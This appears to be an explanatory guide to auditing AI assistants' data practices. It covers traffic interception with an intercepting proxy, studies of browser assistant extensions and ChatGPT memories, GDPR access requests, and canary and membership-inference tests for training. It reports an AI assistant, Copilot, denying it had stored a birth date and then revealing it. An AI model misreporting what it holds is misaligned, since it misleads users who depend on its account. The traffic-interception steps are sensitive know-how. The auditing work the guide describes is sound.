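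Copying a message history of 100,000 texts, averaging 100 characters each, would mean uploading about 10 megabytes, or perhaps a third of that after compression. An idle assistant has few obvious reasons to upload that much, although a software error report or a batch of photos would look much the same in network traffic.

### Decrypting the traffic

To read what an app sends, the user has to intercept its connection to the server, which encryption normally prevents. When the app connects, the server presents a certificate, a digital document that proves its identity. The app checks that an authority the device trusts has signed the certificate, and an impostor can't produce one that passes this check.

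An intercepting proxy impersonates the servers an app contacts so that the user can read the data the app sends them. Mitmproxy, a free program of this kind, creates its own certificate for each server. The user adds the proxy's signing authority to the device's trusted list, so the app accepts these certificates and encrypts its data for the proxy. The proxy decrypts the data, saves a readable copy, encrypts the data again and passes it to the real server, so the app works as usual.

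For the invented case, the procedure would go like this:

1. Set up a spare phone or a new browser profile, with a new account at the provider and nothing private on it. The proxy will record passwords along with everything else.
2. Install the proxy on a computer, send the test device's traffic through it and add its certificate to the device.
3. Open an ordinary website and check that its text appears in the recording. Otherwise, an empty result later on could simply mean that the proxy isn't working.
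4. Give the assistant the same permissions it has on the real device, then leave it idle while a text arrives that contains an odd, made-up phrase.
5. Ask for an email summary, and save this as a separate recording.
6. Search both recordings for the phrase and note which server received it. Apps can compress or encode text, so a plain search may miss it.
7. Remove the proxy's certificate from the device.

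If the phrase appears in the idle recording, the app has sent a message that nobody gave it. This supports the claim that the provider collects messages, regardless of what the assistant says. Whether the user agreed to the collection depends on the permissions and the prompts that came with them.

Anyone comfortable installing developer tools can do this for a website or browser extension. Phone apps are harder because most apps on recent versions of Android ignore certificates the user has added.

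### An audit of ten browser assistants

Vekaria, Canino and colleagues used an intercepting proxy to examine ten popular AI assistants for the Chrome browser (*Big Help or Big Brother?*, 2025). The assistants are extensions, small programs that run inside the browser and can read the pages a person opens. The most popular, Sider, had about four million installations.

The researchers ran mitmproxy on a dedicated laptop and started each experiment with a fresh browser profile. They tested every assistant on 20 websites, for a total of 200 experiments. Ten of the sites were public, such as CNN and Wikipedia. The other ten held private material, and the researchers logged in to them with their own accounts. These included a university health portal, Gmail, a bank and the US tax authority's refund page. On each site, they asked the assistant to summarise the page and then to answer a question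 about its content.

Most of the assistants sent page text to their own servers, and on private sites this included medical records, grades and whole email threads. This is less worrying because the researchers had pressed a button asking for a summary, which requires the text. Perplexity's extension, however, sent only the page's address. Perplexity's server then tried to fetch the page itself, so it couldn't read anything behind a login. Another assistant, Wiseone, asked for consent on each new website.

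The data that a summary didn't require is more telling:

| What the extension sent | Which assistants | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Text typed into forms, including a Social Security number | Merlin | Its own servers |
| The user's question, word for word | Merlin | Google Analytics |
| Identifiers for the user or the chat | Sider, Merlin, TinaMind | Google's analytics services |
| The address of the page the user was reading | Harpa, MaxAI | Mixpanel, an analytics company |
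| Earlier chat history | Merlin, MaxAI, Harpa, Copilot | Their own servers |

The researchers also found from the Harpa extension's traffic that it collected health records, academic records and personal messages, although its Chrome store page stated "we do not collect or sell userdata". Users could have found a hint in Harpa's data disclosures, where, according to the study, it declared that it handles website content.

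None of the ten assistants appeared to monitor scrolling, clicks or page visits when the user wasn't using them. Sider and Copilot may count as exceptions, because they automatically generated an answer whenever someone searched Google.

The researchers conclude that some of this collection violated US laws on health and education records, but traffic alone can't establish that. HIPAA, the health privacy law, mainly binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, and it is doubtful whether it covers an extension a patient chose to install.

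### Testing whether the assistants built profiles

Traffic also can't show what a provider does with data once it arrives. To find out whether the assistants were building profiles, Vekaria and colleagues examined their answers. They invented a rich man, born in 1989, who lives in southern California and loves horse sports. They revealed his location, age, gender, wealth and interests one at a time, for instance by Googling a question that mentioned living in Beverly Hills. After each disclosure, they asked the assistant a yes-or-no question, such as whether he lived in southern California.

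They then asked all five questions together, followed by a request for three holiday activities. They counted the answer as personalised if at least one activity involved horses. Finally, they repeated both requests in a new browser tab to check whether the assistant still had information about him.

The researchers compared four situations. In the first, they revealed the facts through searches. In the second, they only browsed pages that hinted at the facts, and in the third they also had the assistant summarise those pages. In the fourth, the control, they revealed nothing. They ran every experiment three times and took the majority answer.

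Searching produced the clearest signs of profiling. Four assistants, ChatGPT for Google, Copilot, Monica and Sider, picked up all five facts and still suggested horse-related activities in a new tab. Harpa's answers reflected all five facts within the conversation but not in a new tab, which looks more like ordinary conversational context than a stored profile. Perplexity and TinaMind showed no strong signs of profiling.

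The control weakens the result for Monica and Sider. Both assistants answered yes to the questions about his age and love of horses even when the researchers had revealed nothing about him. The questions mention the 1980s and equestrian sports, and the researchers suspect that the assistants treated these details as facts about the user. Without the control, those answers would have looked like proof of profiling. The other three facts are better evidence, because the assistants didn't answer yes about them in the control.

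The evidence that the assistants learned from browsing alone is weaker. Merlin and MaxAI seemed to learn about the horses, but the researchers asked their questions in the tab they had been browsing in, so the assistants may have read a page that was still open. The researchers also couldn't be sure that every experiment started clean. When they had to reuse an account, they deleted its history first, but they acknowledge that the provider could have kept a copy on its servers.

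### Why clean traffic settles so little

Finding an unexpected message in an app's outgoing traffic is strong evidence that the provider collects data, but not finding one is much weaker evidence that it collects nothing, because there are many ways to miss one.

One obstacle is certificate pinning, which makes an app accept only certificates its developer chose in advance. A pinned app refuses to connect through the proxy even when the device trusts the proxy. Experts can sometimes get around this by modifying the app, but most users will only see an error. Banks and other careful developers use pinning to keep out attackers, so it isn't a sign of guilt. If pinning blocks the check, the claim stays unresolved, and the reason to record is that the app's traffic was unreadable.

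An app may also behave differently on different days or accounts. Suppose it uploads messages on one day in 20, at random. Someone who records its traffic for a week has about a 70% chance (0.95⁷) of seeing no uploads. They would need to record for 59 days to bring that chance below 5%. If the provider has turned uploading on for only one account in ten, a test with a single account has a 90% chance of missing it, however long the recording runs.

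Muse already differs between accounts because Meta's employees can test features that the public doesn't have, according to UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats*. A new account may also contain little data for an assistant to use, which makes it safer to test but less like the account the user is worried about.

Some data never passes through the user's device. If someone links a mailbox to an assistant, the provider's servers can fetch the emails directly from the email company's servers, and the proxy at home records nothing. The proxy also doesn't record data that one company passes to another, or that a provider combines from several of its own products.

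The messages might even come from someone else's device. A friend who installs ChatGPT's Messages plugin makes both sides of their conversations searchable, including texts from people who never agreed to it. In the invented case, the user could inspect all the settings and data on their own phone without discovering that the provider had received their messages from a friend's Mac.

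## Getting the provider's records

Messages that reach a provider from a phone, a linked mailbox or a friend's Mac all end up in the provider's records, and users can see parts of those records. The settings page takes a minute to read, and the memory page takes a few more. A downloadable copy of the account's data can take a week to arrive, and a formal access request can take a month or longer. It helps to save copies of these records before changing anything.

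### The settings page

The settings page shows what the user currently allows. In ChatGPT, the switch for training is called "Improve the model for everyone", according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Memory has a separate switch, so the assistant may still keep notes about someone who has turned off training.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a policy review by Jennifer King, Kevin Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University, concludes that all six developers it examined train on consumers' chats by default. The researchers read 28 documents, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They needed so many because the main privacy policies often left out practices that the companies described elsewhere, and OpenAI's rules were spread over at least six documents. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in the chat window because its written policies didn't mention AI training.

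Anthropic says in *Is my data used for model training?* that it uses chats with its assistant, Claude, for training if "you choose to allow us". King and colleagues, however, count Claude as on by default, because Anthropic announced a move to an opt-out system in August 2025. Both descriptions could be accurate if the choice appears with sharing already selected, so Claude users should check the switch itself. According to the Stanford review, Anthropic keeps the data for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise.

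Apple used to say it didn't train its foundation models, the general models behind its AI features, on users' private data. It has now added an exception for people who agree to contribute, according to iphone-ticker.de's *Apple: KI-Training jetzt doch mit persönlichen Nutzerdaten*. Since 14 September 2026, people who turn on Siri AI, the new assistant in iOS 27, have seen a screen offering "Share Audio and Text" or "Not Now". Tsai (2026), in *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models*, quotes 9to5Mac's report that Apple collects the same types of data as before from people who opt in. Apple can now use that data to train its foundation models, as well as Siri and Dictation.

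| Assistant | Are chats used for training by default? | What else to know | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, on personal accounts | Rating a reply can release the whole conversation for training, even after opting out | OpenAI, late 2026 |
| Claude | The user chooses, according to Anthropic; yes, according to the Stanford review | Anthropic may also use chats flagged for safety review | Anthropic |
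| Gemini | Yes | The review's text and its summary table disagree on whether there is a clear way to opt out | Stanford review, May 2025 policies |
| Meta AI | Yes | No clear way to opt out | Stanford review, May 2025 policies |
| Copilot | Yes | Users can opt out, and Microsoft excludes the contents of uploaded files | Stanford review, May 2025 policies |
| Amazon Nova | Apparently yes | The policies specify no way to opt out | Stanford review, May 2025 policies |
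| Siri AI | No, the user must opt in | Apple keeps some details of requests, such as their category, whatever the user chooses | iphone-ticker.de, September 2026 |

The four rows from May 2025 are old enough that anyone using those products should check the current page.

Even when the switch is off, OpenAI may train on conversations from Daybreak, a programme for sensitive security work, and its coding tool Codex has a separate setting for the user's coding environment. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that opting out doesn't remove a user's data from models the company has already trained or from training that has already started. So a user who finds the switch off also needs to know when it was last on.

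### Why a setting is only a promise

A setting records the user's choice and the provider's promise to respect it. It doesn't show what data the software sends or what the provider does with that data.

A bug in iOS 15 turned on "Improve Siri & Dictation", a setting that lets Apple keep and review recordings of users' requests, for some iPhone users who had declined it. Their phones then uploaded recordings to Apple, as MacRumors' *iOS 15.4 Beta 2 Fixes Bug* (2022) reported. Apple confirmed the bug to the technology site ZDNet, saying it "inadvertently enabled the setting for a small portion of devices", according to iPhone in Canada's *iOS 15 Bug Caused Some Users’ Siri Conversations to Be Recorded* (2022).

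With iOS 15.2, Apple turned the setting off for many users while it fixed the problem, and with iOS 15.4 it asked them again. Digital Trends reported that Apple also said it had deleted the audio from all affected devices. Users had to take Apple's word for the deletion and the "small portion", which could still be a lot of people given how many iPhones there are.

People who had declined had little reason to look at the setting again. If they had looked, they might have found it on and assumed they had agreed to it at some point. A dated screenshot of the original choice would have helped show that they had declined. But a screenshot showing "off" can't prove that the phone uploaded nothing, so the traffic checks are still useful for someone who has turned everything off.

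### The memory page

The memory page lists some of what an assistant has stored about a user. In the invented case, it is the best place to look for a note such as "prefers short summaries".

ChatGPT's current memory page shows a summary, which OpenAI says may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary or drawn from sources it doesn't display individually. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but doesn't delete the original source. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory made from it.

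Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, measured how much such pages leave out. They invented two people with about 83 personal details each, including health conditions and financial information, and chose unusual values a model was unlikely to guess. In June and July 2026, they mentioned these details in conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. They then deleted the chats but kept the saved memory.

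The researchers checked each assistant's memory page, if it had one, and asked the assistant what it remembered, first in general and then one detail at a time. They counted a detail as stored if it was on the page or the assistant could state it. On average, the visible memory contained about 20% fewer details than they counted as stored.

An assistant's denial is unreliable here too. Copilot said it hadn't stored one invented person's birth date, then revealed the date when the researchers rephrased the request.

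Some of the hidden material may have come from deleted chats that the providers had not yet fully removed from their systems. When a user turns off ChatGPT's use of past chats, for example, OpenAI can take up to 30 days to delete what it derived from them. A similar delay could explain why all five assistants still revealed some details 48 hours after the researchers had deleted both the chats and the memories. For the first month, a user can't tell whether a deletion is slow or has failed.

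Another part of the experiment suggests an innocent explanation for the invented case. The researchers pasted in emails and documents containing phrases such as "remember", then asked for help with the text, such as a summary. Copilot stored 65.1% of the details in these conversations, compared with 39.8% in ordinary ones, and Claude's share rose from 31.3% to 47.0%. The trigger words may not explain the whole increase, because these conversations were also shorter and presented the details in one block. Still, if the user pasted an email saying "remember that I need the figures by Friday", the assistant may have saved that as a note and so, in a fairly literal sense, learned from the user's messages.

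A memory page also shows only current memories. Ikeda and Ishikawa point out that users can't see there what the system has discarded. Some ChatGPT accounts offer a version history for saved memories, which is worth checking before editing anything.

### The downloadable export

An export is a copy of account data that the provider's software compiles on request. ChatGPT users can request one in the settings or through OpenAI's Privacy Portal, but people with Business or Enterprise accounts have to ask the workspace owner. The export can take up to seven days, and the link from a settings request expires after 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*. The ZIP file contains the chat history, other account data and a viewer for searching it. The export doesn't restore deleted chats.

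In the invented case, the user should search the export for names and phrases from texts they never pasted into a chat. A match would show that ChatGPT had the text, and the surrounding conversation may show when and how ChatGPT received it. Finding no match would leave the claim unresolved, because the provider may hold data that isn't in the export. OpenAI's description of the export doesn't mention training records or a list of companies that received the data.

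An export can nevertheless contain more than the user sees on the screen, and researchers have used this to study how ChatGPT's memory works.

### What 2,050 ChatGPT memories contained

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people recruited through Prolific, a site for paid studies. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. They used the right of access in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, to obtain their data, then donated it to the researchers. According to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which describes the collection, participants had to donate their conversations but could keep back other files, such as uploaded images and PDFs.

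The conversation files included a record of ChatGPT's internal tools, one of which, called "bio", saved memories. Each time it saved one, it left an entry reading "Model set context updated", with a link to the message before it. The researchers followed these links to match 2,050 memories, from 65 of the 80 participants, to the user messages that had triggered them.

A user with an export from that period can search it for the same phrase to find which message led to which note. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reports that OpenAI has since rebuilt the memory system, so this search may not work for newer notes.

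The researchers' four main findings depend heavily on how they coded the memories:

| Finding | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT created 96% of memories unprompted | They searched the user's message for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and found them in only 84 cases |
| 28% contained personal data | GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled each memory using definitions from the GDPR |
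| 52% contained psychological insights | GPT-4o looked for seven kinds of mental state, including desires, emotions and beliefs |
| 84% were grounded in what users had said | They calculated how many of a memory's words also appeared in the user's history |

The 96% figure may be slightly high. A word search misses requests phrased differently, and 30 of the 65 participants with memories mainly used languages other than English. But the search would have to miss a great many requests to change the overall finding that ChatGPT nearly always decided what to save. OpenAI's policy allows this for information that might be useful later.

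The 28% figure probably understates the share of memories that legally count as personal data. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, which would cover almost any memory stored in someone's account, even one about their taste in music. GPT-4o seems to have applied a narrower test, closer to whether the memory itself identified the person or described their circumstances. Its labels were also the least reliable part of the coding. Two researchers who labelled 100 memories by hand agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with the model only 74% of the time.

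GPT-4o also identified data from the GDPR's special categories, such as health, religion or sexual orientation, in 7% of memories. About 35% of participants had health information saved. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks, so this is a second promise that didn't match the records.

Much of what "psychological insights" covers is less alarming than the term suggests. The most common kind, found in 73% of these memories, was desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals. A note that someone likes short summaries would probably count as a psychological insight, as would one of the paper's examples, a note that someone has been feeling lonely despite having friends. The model's labels matched the researchers' about 93% of the time here.

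The 84% figure is the average overlap in wording between a memory and the user's history, not the share of memories that were accurate. That history includes earlier memories that ChatGPT had written. A long history will contain many of the words in any short note. When the researchers compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the overlap fell to 47%.

In a separate, more informative test, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the conversation. It rated 77% as stated by the user, directly or in other words, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. For example, when one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved a note that they liked Nirvana, which GPT-4o rated as weakly supported. Some of the unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files, which weren't in GPT-4o's input.

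The researchers also trained other models to imitate ChatGPT's memory and to reword questions so they revealed less about the user. "I really need to quit smoking cannabis", for instance, became a general question about strategies for quitting. In a small test of 36 questions, nearly all the reworded questions were less personal, and most still produced a similar answer.

The sample can't show how common any of this is among ChatGPT users in general. The participants were heavy users, almost three-quarters were men, and all were willing to give strangers their chat histories. The study covers one company and an older version of its memory. The study also can't show whether the memories made ChatGPT's answers better, or whether OpenAI held other data about the participants that it left out of their exports.

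### Making an access request

An access request can cover information that an export leaves out, because you ask the company to explain how it uses the data as well as provide a copy. *How to Drill Into Silos* (2024), a guide to collecting such data for research, recommends citing Article 15 of the GDPR, the right of access. A request under Article 20, the right to move data to another service, may return much less.

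A request for the invented case would ask for:

| Ask for | What the answer could show |
|---|---|
| A copy of all personal data, including messages, files, stored notes and activity logs | Whether the provider holds messages you never gave it |
| The source of each type of data, including any connected app or other company | Whether a message came from your pasted text, your phone or somewhere else |
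| The purposes for which the provider used each type | Uses other than summarising email, such as advertising |
| The recipients, by name | Which other companies received the data |
| How long the provider will keep it | Whether the data will outlast your account |
| Inferences about you, such as interests or preferences | What the provider has concluded from your messages |
| Whether your data was used in training, with dates and the settings that applied | Whether "improved" meant a change to a shared model |

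Article 15 covers most of this list directly. Training also belongs in the answer because it is a purpose, although the article doesn't mention it. California's privacy law gives residents a similar right, but a company can describe its sources and recipients by category instead of naming them. King and colleagues think inferences about a person may also fall under the California law.

Under the GDPR, a company has one month to answer a request. It can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several, but it must tell them so within the first month. In California, a company has 10 business days to confirm that it received the request and 45 calendar days to answer it, which it can extend once by another 45. Some companies leave the files online for only a few days, so a person who doesn't check regularly may miss them.

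Published research on these requests mostly covers social media and other online services, so there is little evidence on how completely AI companies answer them. Those other services have answered them poorly. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025), an audit of the data that Instagram, TikTok and YouTube provide, found that the platforms failed to disclose why they used the data, how long they kept it and which outside parties received it. A user would need this information to check whether a provider had used data for anything other than improving its service. TikTok's files were more complete and consistent than those of the other two platforms.

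### When the answer is incomplete

The first step is to work out what is missing. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) compared the answers of Amazon, Google, Apple and other large services with their own privacy policies, and users can do the same. If the policy lists voice recordings and the answer contains none, the user can ask whether the company holds any. Screenshots can help the user identify specific missing items. A company can less easily overlook "the note about my deadlines that was on my memory page on 3 November" than a complaint that the file seems incomplete.

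The user may also need to follow up more than once. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) helped workers request their data, first asking each company to confirm whether it held any. When a company denied having data or withheld it, the workers' requests were followed up to three times. One form offered only preset options and used a no-reply address, so the workers couldn't respond to an incomplete answer. In that situation, the user can write to the company's data protection officer, whose contact details should be in its privacy policy. If that fails, they can complain to the data protection authority or, in California, to the state's privacy agency.

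If records are missing from the answer, the company may have deleted them or removed their link to the user, so the gap doesn't prove that it is hiding something. According to Engadget's *You should probably have the "Improve Siri & Dictation" setting off*, for example, Apple labels Siri recordings with a random identifier instead of the person's Apple Account, and the identifier changes several times an hour. This protects the speaker, but Apple probably can't find their recordings when they ask for them.

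Messages that arrived through a friend's Mac are also difficult to get, because the provider may have stored them under the friend's account, where a search for the user's account wouldn't find them. Giving the provider the phone number and email addresses that appear in the messages might help it search beyond the user's account. Even if it finds the messages, it can withhold parts of the conversation to protect the friend's privacy.

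## Tracing where personal data was used

The answer to an access request depends on what the provider searches and agrees to release. A user can get independent evidence by planting invented information where an assistant might find it, then checking whether it appears in the assistant's output. This works quite well for memory and connected accounts. It also works in principle for training, but one person can rarely plant enough text to have a detectable effect on a large model.

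### Planting facts to test memory and retrieval

A user who wants to know whether the assistant has access to their text messages could ask a friend to text them five made-up facts, such as "Maribel has named her boat the Kestrel". Maribel doesn't exist, so an assistant that correctly names her boat has either received the text or made a lucky guess.

The test has to make lucky guesses rare and their probability easy to calculate:

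1. For each fact, list 20 plausible answers, such as 20 birds a boat might be named after, and let a random number generator pick one.
2. Write the lists and the picks on paper, with the date. Don't type them into the assistant or any account it can reach.
3. Ask the friend to work the facts into ordinary texts, sent from a phone with no AI assistant on it.
4. After a few days, open a new chat for each fact and ask the assistant to choose from the 20 answers, in shuffled order. Count only its first reply, and count "I don't know" as a miss.
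5. Ask the same questions from a new account that has no access to the messages.

An assistant that never received the texts has at most a 1 in 20 chance of getting each fact right. At 1 in 20, the probability of getting exactly three right is 10 × (1/20)³ × (19/20)², where 10 is the number of ways to choose three facts from five. Adding the small chances of getting four or five right gives a probability of about 0.001 for three or more.

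| Facts recovered, out of five | Probability of doing at least this well by guessing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.12%, or about 1 in 860 |
| 4 | 0.003% |
| 5 | 0.00003% |

These figures hold only if the picks are random. People who choose for themselves tend to pick popular answers, and so do language models, so the two could easily match by coincidence. With random picks, even a model that always answers "Kestrel" will be right only once in 20.

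The new account in step 5 should do no better than chance. If it does, the questions are probably giving the answers away.

It also helps to plant a second set of facts somewhere the assistant is allowed to read, such as a chat with memory turned on. If the assistant can't recover those either, its failure to recover the facts in the texts means very little.

Three correct answers would contradict a statement that the assistant has no access to the user's texts. They wouldn't show how the assistant got the information, since a notification, a screenshot or a synced database could supply the same words. They also wouldn't show that the texts had improved the email summaries. To compare several places, such as texts, a mailbox and a calendar, the user needs a separate set of five facts for each. With only one fact in each of five places, there is a 23% chance that a lucky guess will wrongly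 suggest the assistant used data from at least one of them.

To distinguish memory from retrieval, the user can disconnect the accounts, withdraw the permissions and ask about facts they haven't asked about yet. If the assistant still answers correctly, the provider has kept a copy or notes. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) applies the same logic to a model that keeps facts in an external database. With retrieval switched off, the model almost never returned a deleted answer, so the information that survived deletion was mainly in the stored records, not in the model.

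### A random string to test training

Testing whether data was used to train a model requires a different kind of planted information, because a fact may have to appear many times in the training data before the model can reproduce it. Researchers often plant a canary, a random string that nobody would write by chance, and look for a slight change in the probability the model assigns to it.

The user generates 1,000 random strings of the same length and picks one at random. They put only that string in the data they are asking about, such as emails they paste into chats, and keep the other 999 private. Once the provider has released a model that could have trained on the data, the user measures the probability the model gives each string, which is the product of the probabilities it gives to each piece of the string in turn. The user then ranks all 1,000 strings from most to least probable.

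Suppose the planted string ranks fourth out of 1,000. If the model never trained on it, only the random pick distinguishes it from the others, so it is equally likely to land at any rank. The probability that it ranks fourth or better is therefore p = 4/1,000 = 0.004.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) proves the general rule that if a tester picks the planted string at random from N candidates and accuses the provider whenever it ranks in the top k, the chance of a false accusation is at most k/N. The tester doesn't need to know anything about the model's other training data. The model may favour some strings, but the random pick is no more likely to land on those than on any others.

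The rule requires that the planted string not influence the rest of the model's training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model trained on the web without her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because its training data would include reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia articles about him. A meaningless string in a private email is much safer, since nobody is likely to discuss it.

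The user should also decide in advance which model to test. Trying ten models and reporting the best rank could raise the chance of a false alarm from 0.4% to about 4%.

A p-value of 0.004 means that a result at least this strong would occur 0.4% of the time if the provider hadn't trained on the data, not that there is a 0.4% chance the provider is innocent. As with the assistant's claims of improvement, the strength of the evidence also depends on how often the result would occur if the accusation were true. Suppose a string planted in one person's emails leaves such a faint trace that it would rank in the top four only 1% of the time even after training. That rank is then only 2.5 times as likely if the provider trained on the emails as if it didn't, which is fairly weak evidence.

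### How many copies it takes

*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) describes a natural experiment with BLOOM-176B, a large model whose training data is mostly public. The data already contained hashes, random-looking codes that software produces from files, and some appeared many times. The researchers compared the model's scores for these hashes with its scores for newly generated random codes. They could reliably detect a hash once it had occurred about 90 times. One long hash scored clearly differently from the random codes after only 12 occurrences, while some that occurred often, but within a single document, scored almost the same as the random codes.

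Ninety copies is manageable for a website with thousands of pages, but a lot for someone pasting emails into a chat. In smaller experiments by Wei and colleagues, the signal weakened as the training data grew, though using larger models partly offset this.

Publishers and authors have the same problem. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, inserted invented sequences, or "traps", into books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on those books. Their detection method reached an AUC of only 0.75, even for long traps repeated many times. AUC is the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen item from the training data than to one from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

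Repetition also makes a canary easier to remove, since developers routinely delete duplicate text before training. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore uses slightly altered copies of a canary. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, planted an invented fact in many different wordings. They picked the attributes of a fictitious "Heritage Pie" at random from lists, making it an Argentine dish of pheasant, okra and papaya. These documents passed the standard duplicate filters and a tougher filter that caught random strings.

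Cui and colleagues further trained a model with 7 billion parameters on data that included 1,000 documents about the pie, then trained it to answer quiz questions. It named the right attributes 76.5% of the time. This test needs only the model's answers, so it would work on an ordinary chat product. But the researchers mixed their documents into only 100 million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), far less than a commercial model is trained on.

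### Why membership inference can't prove training

Most people wonder about training only after the provider has their data, when it is too late to plant anything in it. They can still try membership inference, which uses a model's outputs to infer whether a particular text was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, developed it for models that sort records into categories, and later researchers adapted it to language models.

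Models tend to give higher probability to text they have trained on. They also give high probability to predictable text, such as "I hope this email finds you well", whether or not they trained on the email containing it. Detection methods therefore adjust for how predictable a text is. One of the simplest, Zlib, divides the model's error on the text by the size of the text after compression.

Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that this method can't prove a commercial model was trained on someone's data, because nobody knows how often it would give a positive result when the provider hadn't used the data. Measuring that would require retraining the model without the text and checking how the retrained model scores it. Outsiders can't do this, and it would be extremely expensive even for the provider.

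A user might try to get around this by comparing old emails with emails written after the model's training data was collected. The new emails can't have been in the training data, but they also mention different projects and events, so a method that appears to detect training may just be detecting the date. Unsent drafts of the old emails make a slightly better comparison, but they are usually rougher than the sent versions, which recipients may also have quoted elsewhere.

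Researchers can make a fair comparison when a developer publishes its training data. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) did this with OLMo 2, a family of fully open models. They matched texts from inside and outside the training data on vocabulary and, where they could, on quality and date. They tested 18 methods on models with up to 32 billion parameters. Zlib and a far more elaborate method tied for the best average AUC, 0.68. Given one text from the training data and one from outside, Zlib would put them in the wrong order about a third of the time.

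The benchmark included chat conversations, the kind of data an assistant's users would worry about, but maths problems were the easiest to detect. Deliberately mismatching the two groups of texts changed the AUC of some methods by as much as 0.42. A careless choice of comparison emails could therefore affect the result more than whether the provider had trained on the user's emails.

More computing power hasn't solved the problem. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) reports a stronger method that trains many comparison models. It could detect training data in models with up to a billion parameters, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

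*On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) concludes that membership inference is not enough evidence on its own in copyright disputes. The paper notes that the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a case about training on books, relied on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model.

Getting the model to reproduce a long private passage is much better evidence. If a new account with no memory or connected apps types the first few words of an old email and the model continues with three distinctive sentences, word for word, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The user still has to check that the email isn't posted publicly. Zhang, Das and colleagues accept this kind of extraction as sound evidence if the prompt is short, the passage is long and many other continuations would have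 been plausible. Few users will see this, because models can't reproduce most of their training text exactly.

### Why finding nothing proves little

A model can train on someone's emails without any of these tests detecting it. One person's text is a tiny share of the data, and the model may process it only once. Filters may remove the canary before training, or stop the assistant from repeating private-looking text afterwards. If the provider trains on summaries of emails, as Google does with material from connected Gmail accounts, the summaries will probably leave out a random string, though they might keep an invented fact.

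*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) warns that canaries inserted early in training can give very different results from those inserted late. A user can't control when in training their canaries are inserted or how soon the provider trains its next model.

Most chat products also don't show the probabilities used in the ranking test. Some providers offer them to developers through a separate interface, but that interface may not use the same model as the app. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes an alternative that uses only text. The tester gives the model the start of a passage, collects many continuations and measures how closely they resemble the real ending. The tester still needs a fair comparison group.

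Testing a whole collection of emails can help because weak signals from many texts add up. In *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) propose a test for showing that a model did not train on a collection. Two models that have never trained on a set of documents tend to rank them similarly by how hard they are to predict, and the test relies on this similarity. On a set of Wikipedia articles, the rankings of two such models had a correlation of 0.84. After one of them trained on the articles, the correlation fell to 0.25.

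The test needs about 100 documents, which most people's mailboxes could supply. The tester also needs access to the probabilities the provider's model assigns, and a second model that they can retrain and that has certainly never seen the emails. The test worked on every dataset the researchers tried, but its error rate isn't guaranteed because nothing in the test is picked at random. An ordinary user of a chat product will usually be unable to confirm or refute the provider's claim that it didn't train on their messages.

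### Checking a promised deletion

Planted facts can also test whether a provider has deleted what it promised to delete. Asking about a fact can put it back into memory, so the user needs ten facts this time. They ask about five before the deletion, to confirm that the assistant knows them, and about the other five afterwards.

They then delete the relevant chats, memories and files, and the original messages, including the copies on the friend's phone, because the assistant might otherwise retrieve the facts again. After the provider's stated deletion period, which can be 30 days for ChatGPT, they ask about the remaining five in new chats. Three correct answers would contradict the promise, and the probability of getting them by luck is again 0.001.

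A fact can survive deletion if the assistant's memory software has already copied it into a summary. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving assistants invented secrets, letting the software summarize them, and deleting the original record. One direct question recovered the secret from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in about two-thirds of cases, and never from matching assistants that had not received the secrets. When the software also deleted every summary made from the record and rebuilt them from the remaining data, the secrets stopped coming back.

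The researchers left the summaries in place on purpose, so the two-thirds figure doesn't measure how often commercial products fail. They also found that their scoring software had counted some replies as failures because the secret was in the wrong part of the answer. Anyone running the test by hand should read the whole reply.

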